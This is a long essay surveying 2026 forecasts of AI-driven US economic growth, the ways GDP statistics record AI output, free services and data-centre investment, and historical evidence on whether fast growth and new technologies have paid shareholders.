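Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept their mathematics but expect machines to take over the remaining human tasks sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains nothing particular to AI, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. In the model, new ideas improve every task in fixed proportions, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't treat AI research as a separate category, so AI cannot speed up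 its own improvement. And because Jones and Tonetti fit the model to several decades of data, it cannot reflect what the last three to five years have shown about AI.

The last two objections are stronger than the one about incentives. Companies already had good reason to automate bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, but they automated less than 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Faster automation would require a greater ability to automate.

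Coey also proposes adding digital workers, who would accumulate through investment as machines do. This would relieve the shortage of human labour, but only in tasks that digital workers can perform. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring an old building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Software alone can do neither. Coey acknowledges that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a rival model.

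In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. McCluskey attributes nearly all of the difference to robots, and predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade and that AI will exceed human productivity at whichever hard-to-automate tasks growth requires. Once no weak link requires human labor, McCluskey argues, the elasticity no longer matters, and energy and other physical inputs become the main limits.

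This follows from Jones and Tonetti's own equations, in which full automation produces explosive growth. The weak part of the argument is the robot forecast. McCluskey bases it partly on METR's measurements, which show a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and on similar trends in other tests of cognitive work. McCluskey argues that physical work will follow. Some laboratory robots have become impressively dexterous, but to automate physical work across the economy, robots must also be reliable, cheap and numerous. Even full automation produces only 3.3 percent growth in the AK model if machines remain as expensive as today's capital.

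McCluskey also doubts that growth requires tasks such as dementia care. That may be true of growth that comes from building more factories. But GDP counts whatever people buy, and if they spend much of their new income on care from other people, that care will hold down measured growth.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas make a broader case against double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years. They are not sceptical about the technology, and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they argue that growth above 10 percent would require five conditions to hold together:

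1. Firms automate work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

Past technologies give reason to doubt the first condition. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since robot vehicles completed a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US military research agency. AI can spread faster than electricity because it arrives over existing networks, but companies still have to reorganise their work to use it well.

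The second condition concerns how much more people buy of automated goods as they become cheaper. If people buy only slightly more, these goods' share of spending falls, as it did for computers, and further progress in making them adds less to GDP. Spending shifts to goods and services that machines do not fully produce. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and relational goods, whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. Radiology may be a messy job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

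The third condition could fail if workers lose their incomes. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass production must decline under full automation because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. This cannot happen in most growth models, because the owners of machines spend or invest everything they earn. But firms build factories only if they expect to sell the output, and a few very rich owners may not want enough of it. Governments could keep up demand by redistributing income.

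Weak links also make the fourth condition harder to meet. Jones argues that they delay the benefits of AI but can speed up the harm, because an attacker who breaks one link can badly damage an economy that depends on all of them. An AI system superhuman at software engineering might help someone hack the financial system years before AI had automated enough work to raise growth much.

Korinek and colleagues find that automating cognitive research tasks raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back. They consider this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

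Double-digit growth may be more likely than the list of five conditions suggests, because the conditions are not independent. AI that could automate research would also be better at automating everything else. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. Explosive technology growth may not be necessary either. In the AK examples, full automation gave 10 percent growth without it once capital was nearly twice as productive as it is today, though reaching that level would still require technology to improve a good deal.

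Moll has also bet money on slower growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

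Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these four-to-one odds, someone who cared only about the expected payoff would side with MacAskill if they put the chance of fast growth above 20 percent, and with Moll if they put it lower. The 20 percent figure isn't a market forecast, because only five people took part and their reputations were also at stake. The bet's growth threshold is also well above 10 percent. MacAskill's side would lose even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, in which the US economy would be transformed within a generation.

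### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Jones and Tonetti inferred the pace of automation from history. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, instead let the user choose the pace in the Anthropic Institute's model, which then calculates what would follow by 2030.

The user sets five paths for AI: the share of tasks it affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces workers rather than helping them, and how many new human tasks appear for each automated one. Only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are directly exposed. As AI takes over their tasks, some workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and two more settings control how hard that switch is and how slowly wages adjust. The economy can add capital only gradually, so capital owners earn unusually high returns at first. In the long run, competition from new machines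 removes those extra returns, and the gains go to wages.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Average extra growth a year, over four years | 0.4 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Cognitive employment down 4% | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, which the averages don't show. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher.

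The labour share falls in all three scenarios because wages lag behind output. In the extreme scenario it falls to 45 percent. If it would have stayed at 60 percent without AI, total labour income ends up about 1 percent below the no-AI path (1.32 × 0.45 ÷ 0.60) and capital income about 80 percent above it, so capital receives the entire gain. The model cannot show how much of that gain would go to shareholders, because it has only one kind of capital and a perfectly competitive market for final goods.

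In this model, the economy grows at 15 percent a year if AI spreads quickly enough through cognitive work, even with weak links. The elasticity is 0.5, so tasks still hold one another back. The results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because this elasticity is higher and partly because of the assumed pace of automation, which the equations don't determine.

The model's growth estimates could be too low because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030, and further improvement in tasks that machines already did before 2024. Other omissions could make the estimates too high. The model has no recessions, financial crises, political backlash or catastrophes, and unemployed workers do not reduce demand by spending less. Korinek and colleagues also do not distinguish computing power from other capital, so the model cannot show a chip shortage slowing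 the economy.

A survey asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how large the gains would be. The median answers produce results close to the substantial scenario. Most respondents are probably unfamiliar with the elasticity of substitution, so their answers are better evidence of what the public expects from AI than of how it would affect GDP.

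### What economists and other forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public how fast they expected US GDP to grow. The median respondent in every group expected 2.5 percent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

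The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, gives the details in a summary with the same title. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. The economists did expect a lot from AI. On average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and even the moderate scenario included AI that could finish five-day coding tasks and run research laboratories with some independence.

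In the rapid scenario, AI is close to AGI. It matches a competent chief executive and outperforms all software engineers, while robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Even when asked to assume it would happen, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year. The figure for experts more broadly was around 4 percent.

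Economists were very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, giving an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050. They also expected labour force participation to fall from about 62 to 55 percent by then, and attributed half of the decline to AI.

In their written explanations, some economists said that businesses would take years to adopt AI, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Others cited shortages of chips and electricity, an ageing population, trade wars and political instability as obstacles. The respondents who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

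Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. Better AI may therefore do little to bring the forecasts together. Going by their median answers, economists who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their growth forecast by just one percentage point, from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. The survey closed before the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, but such news mainly concerns how fast AI is improving, which was the smaller source of disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may continue to disagree because they start from different beliefs about the world in general.

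The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario seems too low if they took the description literally. If robots did nearly all industrial work faster than people, many of the weak links that justify a low forecast would disappear. Standard growth models would usually imply more than 3.5 percent growth unless the machines were very expensive or people spent most of their income on services provided by humans. On the other hand, the AI insiders who predict 10 to 100 percent growth tend to assume that every bottleneck disappears at about the same time, and no rich economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

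Other forecasts lie between these extremes. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects average US growth of 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession.

| Forecast or scenario | Condition | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median | Respondents' own expectations | 2.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | Rapid AI progress | 3.5% |
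| Moll and Imas, baseline | Next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% |
| Jones, fastest simulation | Machines everywhere improve like computers | 13% in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does almost half of cognitive work | 15% in 2030 |
| McCluskey | Human-level robots by about 2030 | At least 30% by 2040 |

### How these forecasts compare with growth in 2026

Growth from July to September 2026 was 4.3 percent at an annual rate, well above what most of the surveyed forecasters expected and within Moll and Imas's baseline. But one quarter cannot show which forecast is right, and spending on the AI buildout partly lifted this one.

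Productivity growth is a better test than GDP growth because it excludes growth that comes from people working more hours, but it still needs several years of data. Total factor productivity in Jones and Tonetti's figures grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, so a sustained rate of 3 or 4 percent would be a clear break with the past.

Weak growth in 2026 would not rule out the extreme scenario, which hardly differs from the modest one until after 2027. The evidence should be clearer from 2028 onwards. By 2030, growth would be below 3 percent if the median forecasts are right, about 7 percent in Jones's fastest simulation and 15 percent in the extreme scenario. Those differences would be large enough to see even in noisy quarterly data.

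## How much of the gain would GDP record?

Nearly all forecasts of AI-driven growth are for real GDP, which is based on spending. When AI makes something cheaper, the recorded gain depends on how much people still spend on it. If AI provides something for free, GDP may hardly change.

### How statisticians add up unlike goods

To calculate GDP growth, statisticians divide spending on each kind of good by a price index for that good to find the change in quantity. They then average these changes, weighting each by the good's share of spending. If a good accounts for 10 percent of spending and its quantity grows by 5 percent, it adds half a percentage point to GDP growth.

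The weights have to change as spending changes, so US statisticians use a method called chain-weighting. They compare each period only with the one before, calculating growth once at the earlier prices and once at the later prices. They then average the two results and link the averages into a chain.

Suppose people spend $100, $10 of it on AI services. Over ten years the price of those services falls steadily by 90 percent, while the price and quantity of everything else stay the same.

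| Use of AI services | Spending on them | Share of all spending | Rise in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $2 | 2.2% | 4% |
| Rises 3.2 times | $3.20 | 3.4% | 7% |
| Rises tenfold | $10 | 10% | 26% |
| Rises 30 times | $30 | 25% | 76% |

If use rises tenfold, the higher quantity offsets the lower price, so AI keeps its 10 percent weight throughout and real GDP rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26. If use only doubles, AI's weight shrinks along the way, so each further increase in use adds less to real GDP. The second row shows the result with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use.

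Without chaining, measured growth in the tenfold case depends on which prices are used. At the original prices, output rises by 90 percent, because the extra AI services would once have cost $90. At the final prices, it rises by only 10 percent. If prices change gradually, chaining gives a sensible figure in between, 26 percent. But if the whole change happened between one period and the next, the official formula would give 44 percent, so very fast growth would be harder to measure as well as to predict.

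Computers are the best real example. Jones attributes their shrinking share of US business income to rapidly falling prices. When that share peaked at 4.3 percent in the dot-com era, doubling the amount of computing would have raised output by about 3 percent. At today's 3.0 percent, it would raise output by about 2 percent. But the share fell by less than a third while the cost of computing power collapsed, so buyers must have increased their use almost in proportion to the fall in cost. That increase is much closer to the tenfold row than to the doubling row.

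Prices sometimes rise, even in computing. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), Baker notes that demand for chips pushed computer prices up at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### Better AI at the same price

A price index is only useful if it adjusts for changes in quality. If customers spend the same $10 on AI that has become ten times as good, and the index shows no change in price, official output of AI services doesn't grow.

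Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to correct for this in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97 percent a year. Models also wrote longer answers, which reduced the effective decline to 94 percent. By comparison, statistical agencies treat declines of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers. After a similar correction for training, the real output of US AI grew more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by about 144 percent a year, to $219 billion.

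That spending averaged about half a percent of GDP over the two years. If all of it had been for final use, a 21-fold rise in output would have added roughly 1.6 percentage points to growth in 2025. This is close to an upper limit. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic value. Also, most AI output is an intermediate good, which a business buys to make something else. GDP includes intermediate goods only through the price of the final product, to avoid counting them twice.

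Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give examples of final and intermediate purchases. A personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of a US data centre counts as an export. A car maker's subscription for its staff is an intermediate purchase, so it adds to GDP only if the company produces more or better cars, or if the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final users currently buy a large share of AI services, while Korinek and McKelvey think most of the output is intermediate. Nobody has good data on the split. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, cites bank records showing that only 2 to 3 percent of US households pay for AI tools, which suggests that consumers, at least, buy little of the output.

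Services are especially hard to measure. Statisticians often infer their output from revenue, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. If a law firm used AI to halve its fees and the price index missed the cut, the firm would appear to have done half as much work.

New goods cause a related problem because they have no earlier price for a price index to use as a comparison. Korinek and McKelvey cite a study by Jerry Hausman, which found that US statistics overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. An AI that could do something no product had done before would create the same problem.

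### What free AI is worth to its users

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they benefit. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benefit by asking US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value of a month's access.

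That average was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying it by the number of adult users and by 12 months gives an estimated annual consumer surplus, the benefit people receive beyond what they pay, of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

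The offers were hypothetical, and the respondents came from an online panel. The total also depends on a minority who value AI highly. In March the median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. The calculation ignores any value above $500, so the total may be too low.

Even taken at face value, this benefit equals only about 0.6 percent of US GDP, and adding its increase over the past year to output would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. GDP therefore cannot be missing a growth explosion from free AI today, although it could miss a large gain in welfare if AGI provided medical advice or teaching at no charge.

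AI also saves people time on unpaid work at home, which GDP excludes. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in people's lives, they predicted adoption from each household's browsing before ChatGPT's release. Adopters spent more time on online leisure and no less on productive tasks such as job searches and learning. They mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks, so they probably got more done in the same time. A model of how households divide their time implies that adopters became 76 to 176 percent more efficient at those tasks.

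The efficiency figure is less certain than the change in browsing, because Blank and colleagues could not see what people accomplished and had no data from phones. But if it is roughly right, household productivity has improved a lot with almost no effect on GDP. Such an improvement could even reduce GDP, for instance if a family stopped paying a tutor because a chatbot did the job for free.

### The productivity J-curve

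When firms reorganise around a new technology, they retrain staff, clean up data and redesign jobs. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output.

The productivity J-curve is a dip in measured productivity followed by a rise. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who produce $100 of goods a day. When it assigns five of them to redesign its operations around AI, measured output falls to $95 and official productivity falls 5 percent, even though those five workers are building something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 workers are back in production, and output reaches $115. Productivity now appears to have risen 21 percent, because the statistics include the gains from the redesign but never counted the redesign itself as output.

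The J-curve can explain why capable AI has so far had a weak effect on the statistics, but people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing figure. A better test of AI's effect is whether productivity accelerates most in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries, but that the trends have been fairly consistent over time. Because the gap already existed, it is poor evidence of an AI effect. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, however, Imas wrote in March 2026 that the national figures, after large upward revisions, were showing signs of productivity gains from AI.

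### How data centres enter GDP

So far, AI has affected US GDP mainly through investment. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a US company buys $3 million of servers made in Mexico and Taiwan, investment rises by $3 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP does not change. Subtracting imports removes the foreign production that investment already includes, so it does not mean that imports harm the economy.

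Much of the disagreement about AI's contribution to growth comes from whether estimates subtract imports. Gizmodo reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". Furman's figure does not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtract them and estimate that AI contributed about 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025.

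The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues shows how much the answer varies from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures, which appear here beside Knightley's for the Dutch bank ING:

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
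| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

In the first quarter of 2026, 0.73 percentage points was about a third of GDP growth, similar to Knightley's estimate. Both calculations require guessing which spending is for AI, because the national accounts have no such category. Spending on computers, for example, includes ordinary office machines.

AI hardware and software added less to the strong growth in the third quarter of 2026 than the investment figures alone suggest. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first official estimate. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the revised data, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software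 added. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $750 billion on data centres every year, the spending would keep the level of GDP high but add nothing further to growth. Any further growth from the data centres would have to come from the services they sell. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment did. This assumes that the racks stay fully used, rental prices hold up and final users buy much of the output, and a glut of computing power would undermine all three assumptions.

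GDP is also a gross measure, so it includes spending to replace worn-out equipment. If $1 trillion of chips lasts four years, companies must spend $250 billion a year to keep the same capacity. That money counts towards GDP if the chips are made at home, but shareholders cannot receive it as dividends.

### Why recorded growth is not the same as revenue

Companies earn profits from what customers spend, however much the customers benefit, so greater use of a service does not by itself raise revenue. In the earlier example, the price of AI services falls by 90%. If use doubles, sellers' revenue falls from $10 to $2, and even if use rises tenfold, revenue stays at $10. Whether profits also fall depends on costs and competition.

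Shareholders can still gain from falling prices. In the tenfold case, total spending stays at $100, but the average price level falls by about 21 percent, so real GDP rises by 26 percent. A company that earned the same dollar profit as before could pay a dividend that bought 26 percent more. Shareholders get this gain only if profits keep their share of spending.

Free services do not provide even this benefit, since they bring in no revenue and do not lower the price index. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate that Americans received $97 billion of surplus from generative AI in 2024, while four leading suppliers earned about $7 billion from it in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the social gains from major technologies in the late 20th century. AGI developers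 could keep a larger share if they charged for most uses, but a large benefit to users does not guarantee a large profit.

Profits can also grow faster than GDP. When a US data centre buys Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, the purchase may add little to US output, but Nvidia's shareholders receive the profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the national accounts may omit some of the value US chip designers create if statisticians do not fully record it as services exports.

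## Have fast growth and new technologies paid shareholders in the past?

Over the past century, shareholders in fast-growing countries did not, on average, earn more than shareholders in slow-growing ones. Most long samples show a slightly negative relation between growth and returns, though it could be due to chance. New technologies have a more mixed record. People who held railway or internet shares for decades often did as well as the market or a little better, but many who bought near a peak lost most of their money.

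### Growth and returns across countries

Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton of London Business School assembled much of the data for this research in their 2002 book *Triumph of the Optimists*. They compared real stock returns, including dividends, with growth in real GDP per head in 16 countries over the whole 20th century. Returns tended to be somewhat lower in countries that grew faster, with a correlation of −0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

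Jay Ritter of the University of Florida repeated the exercise in *Economic growth and equity returns* and again in a 2012 paper. Alpha Architect's *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?* (2014) summarises the 2012 paper, and *Blinded by Growth* (Estrada, 2012) uses the same data for a shorter period. The most recent study is *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022).

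| Data | Countries | Years | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimson, Marsh and Staunton | 16 | 1900–2000 | −0.27 |
| Dimson, Marsh and Staunton | 16 | 1951–2000 | −0.03 |
| *Economic growth and equity returns* | 16 | 1900–2002 | −0.37 |
| Ritter's 2012 update | 19 developed | 1900–2011 | −0.39 |
| Ritter's 2012 update, in Estrada | 21 | 1970–2011 | −0.04 |
| Ritter's 2012 update | 15 emerging | 1988–2011 | −0.41 |
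| Hsu and colleagues | 21 developed | 1900–2019 | −0.31 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 15 emerging | 1988–2019 | 0.19 |

The eight rows overlap heavily, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. None of the negative figures is reliably different from zero. If growth and returns were unrelated in 21 independent countries, a correlation at least as strong as −0.31 would turn up 17 percent of the time. The real countries provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would, because neighbours such as Belgium and the Netherlands tend to grow together.

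One or two countries can also greatly change the correlation between growth and returns. In Ritter's 2005 data, South Africa had the slowest growth, 0.9 percent a year, but its shares returned 6.7 percent after inflation. Japan grew fastest, at 2.9 percent, and its shares returned 4.1 percent. Without South Africa, the correlation would shrink from −0.37 to −0.24. Nobody has found the strong positive relation that most people expect, but the data don't show that growth harms shareholders.

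The correlation between economic growth and stock returns is slightly more positive for total GDP than for GDP per head. The two measures can differ widely. South Africa's population has grown from about 5 million to 58 million since 1900, so its economy expanded much faster than its output per person. In Estrada's sample of 45 countries, with data starting in 1987 or later and ending in 2010, returns had a correlation of 0.25 with growth in total GDP and 0.20 with growth per head, and neither was statistically significant. GDP per head is the better comparison for AGI, which would raise output without adding people.

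### Returns and earnings per share

Hsu and colleagues also found that real returns in the same 15 emerging markets, mostly from 1996 to 2019, were more closely correlated with growth in earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares) than with growth in GDP per head. The correlation was 0.54 for earnings per share, 0.47 for dividends per share, and 0.27 for GDP per head.

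GDP per head rose in all 15 countries, but real earnings per share fell in 11 of them. In South Korea, GDP per head grew by 3.6 percent a year while earnings per share shrank by 6 percent a year.

The link between earnings and returns is partly arithmetic, since a share's price is its earnings multiplied by its price-earnings ratio. It also depends heavily on Argentina, where earnings per share fell by 20 percent a year. Without Argentina, the correlation would drop from 0.54 to about 0.35 and would no longer be statistically significant. To profit from the link, an investor would have needed to know future earnings growth, which is no easier to forecast than GDP.

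Over shorter periods, even a correct forecast of earnings would not have been enough to predict shareholders' returns. Estrada compares two five-year stretches for a world share index. Earnings per share grew by 8.3 percent a year from 1995 to 1999 and by 8.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. Including dividends, investors gained 140 percent in the first period and lost 4 percent in the second, because the price-earnings ratio rose from about 21 to 31 and then fell to 18.

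### Why growth did not reach shareholders

Dilution explains part of the gap. Bernstein and Arnott estimate it at 2.3 percent a year in the United States. They also compared dividend growth with GDP growth in 16 countries over the 20th century. In the seven countries that escaped heavy war damage, real GDP grew by 3.0 percent a year and real dividends per share by 0.7 percent, also a gap of 2.3 points.

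In the nine countries that wars devastated, the gap was 4.1 points. Their economies recovered well, but rebuilding required a lot of new capital, and the people who supplied it took a large part of the later profits. This is why Bernstein and Arnott suspect that a technological revolution would increase dilution. They argue that rapid obsolescence destroys the value of factories and equipment as surely as bombing does.

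The dividend gap probably overstates dilution. When an index replaces an old company with a young one that pays no dividend, the index's dividends fall even if no company has issued new shares. Companies also wasted some of the profits they kept. Ritter notes that US companies in the 20th century earned just under 7 percent of their share price each year and paid out about 4.5 percent. The remaining 2.5 percent should have raised dividends per share by about 2.5 percent a year, but dividends per share grew by only 0.6 percent a year. Alpha Architect gives the example of General Motors, which reinvested billions in the 1980s and 1990s and later went bankrupt.

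Ritter puts more weight on where growth comes from. Much of East Asia's rapid growth came from moving people off farms and from high saving. If households put their savings into new companies, the profits go to whoever financed them. If existing companies invest their own profits instead, their shareholders get the later income but give up dividends now. Similarly, in the AK model, output rises because people keep adding machines, and investors must help pay for the new machines to share in the income from them.

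Growth also comes from better technology, but competition tends to pass those gains on to customers as lower prices and to workers as higher wages. Ritter argues that technology raises profits only for firms with lasting monopolies, which are rare. Airlines grew into a huge industry without making their owners rich. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton compared 15 long-lived US industries in their Credit Suisse yearbook (2015) and found that tobacco, an old industry in decline, had the highest return. It returned 14.6 percent a year from 1900 to 2014, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 9.6 percent for the whole market.

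Investors may also have paid for the growth in advance. At the start of 2006, Google's share price was 83 times its yearly earnings per share. Over the next four and a half years, earnings per share rose by 359 percent, but Estrada calculates that shareholders gained only 7 percent in total because the price-earnings ratio fell to 19. For whole countries, this explanation works better over 20 or 30 years than over a century, because investors in 1900 could hardly have priced in Japan's growth in the 1960s.

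Finally, a country's stock market differs from its economy. Morningstar's *Economic growth* found a weak negative correlation between growth and stock returns across 41 countries from 1988 to 2015, and points to the many growing firms that have not yet listed. Large listed companies also earn much of their profit abroad. A CFA Institute summary (2015) reports that stock returns in export-dependent countries track world growth more closely than domestic growth. A global portfolio would avoid the mismatch between domestic growth and foreign profits but would still miss the unlisted firms.

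### China since the 1990s

China's growth is the closest example in these data to an AGI-driven boom. From 2000 to 2019, its real GDP per head grew 8.4 percent a year, becoming five times as large. Mainland shares returned 5.5 percent a year after inflation, according to Hsu and colleagues, enough to almost triple an investor's money. Mexican shares did slightly better, returning 5.8 percent a year from 1996 to 2019, although Mexico's GDP per head grew only 1.2 percent a year.

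Dilution and competition cannot explain much of the shortfall in this period, because Chinese earnings per share grew by 7.9 percent a year, almost as fast as GDP per head. The price-earnings ratio must have fallen instead. If it had stayed constant, investors would have received 7.9 percent a year plus dividends. To bring the total return down to 5.5 percent, the ratio had to fall by more than a third over the 20 years, or by more than half if dividends added 2 percent a year. These estimates are rough because the earnings and return figures come from different data providers. Shareholders in 2000 were right to expect rapid growth, but the prices they paid already reflected a good part of it.

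Returns also depended on which Chinese shares an investor could buy. Mainland shares returned 4.4 percent a year from 1993 to 2019, but foreigners could rarely buy them in the 1990s and mostly held Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong or New York. Ritter's 2012 study used an index of these foreign-held shares, and their average return was negative. Switching to mainland shares is the main reason the emerging-market correlation rose from −0.41 in Ritter's study to 0.19 in the later one.

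### Does this evidence apply to AGI?

The samples are too small to rule out a useful positive relation between growth and stock returns. With 15 countries, a measured correlation of 0.19 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.64. A century of data for 21 countries gives a narrower range, from about −0.65 to 0.14, but this assumes that the countries are independent of each other.

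The growth rates are also far below those in AGI scenarios, and even China's stayed below 10 percent a year. In Ritter's 16 countries, the fastest and slowest growth rates differed by only two percentage points a year, so differences in wars, inflation and starting stock prices could easily hide an effect of growth.

None of these countries automated most of its work, either. In the United States, Bernstein and Arnott find that corporate profits stayed at roughly 8 to 10 percent of GDP from 1929 to 2000, apart from the Great Depression. When profits are a constant share of GDP, they grow only as fast as the economy, and dilution leaves existing shareholders with less than that growth. If AGI moved a large part of national income from wages to profits, the profit share would no longer be stable, and that stability produced the historical result. Greenwald and colleagues attribute 40 percent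 of the rise in US share values after 1989 to a smaller shift of income towards shareholders.

Comparing countries also cannot show how returns respond when growth rises everywhere at once or rises unexpectedly. Ritter accepts that unexpected changes in growth move share prices, and Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that high stock returns in one year predict faster growth in the next. The historical record is therefore a good reason not to infer high returns from a high growth forecast, but it is weak evidence that AGI would leave returns unchanged. Past technological revolutions are closer to an unexpected change in growth.

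### How good news can lower share prices

The value of the US stock market fell from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974, and stayed near that level for a decade. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that it fell because investors saw the computer revolution coming. In their account, investors expected large established companies to adopt the new technology slowly and lose business to firms that were not yet listed or did not yet exist.

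Suppose listed companies earn constant profits, which investors discount at 7 percent a year. News arrives that new firms will take half of those profits, starting in ten years. The listed companies are immediately worth 25 percent less, although their profits will not change for a decade. This is true even if total profits in the economy will double, because the extra profits will belong to the owners of other firms.

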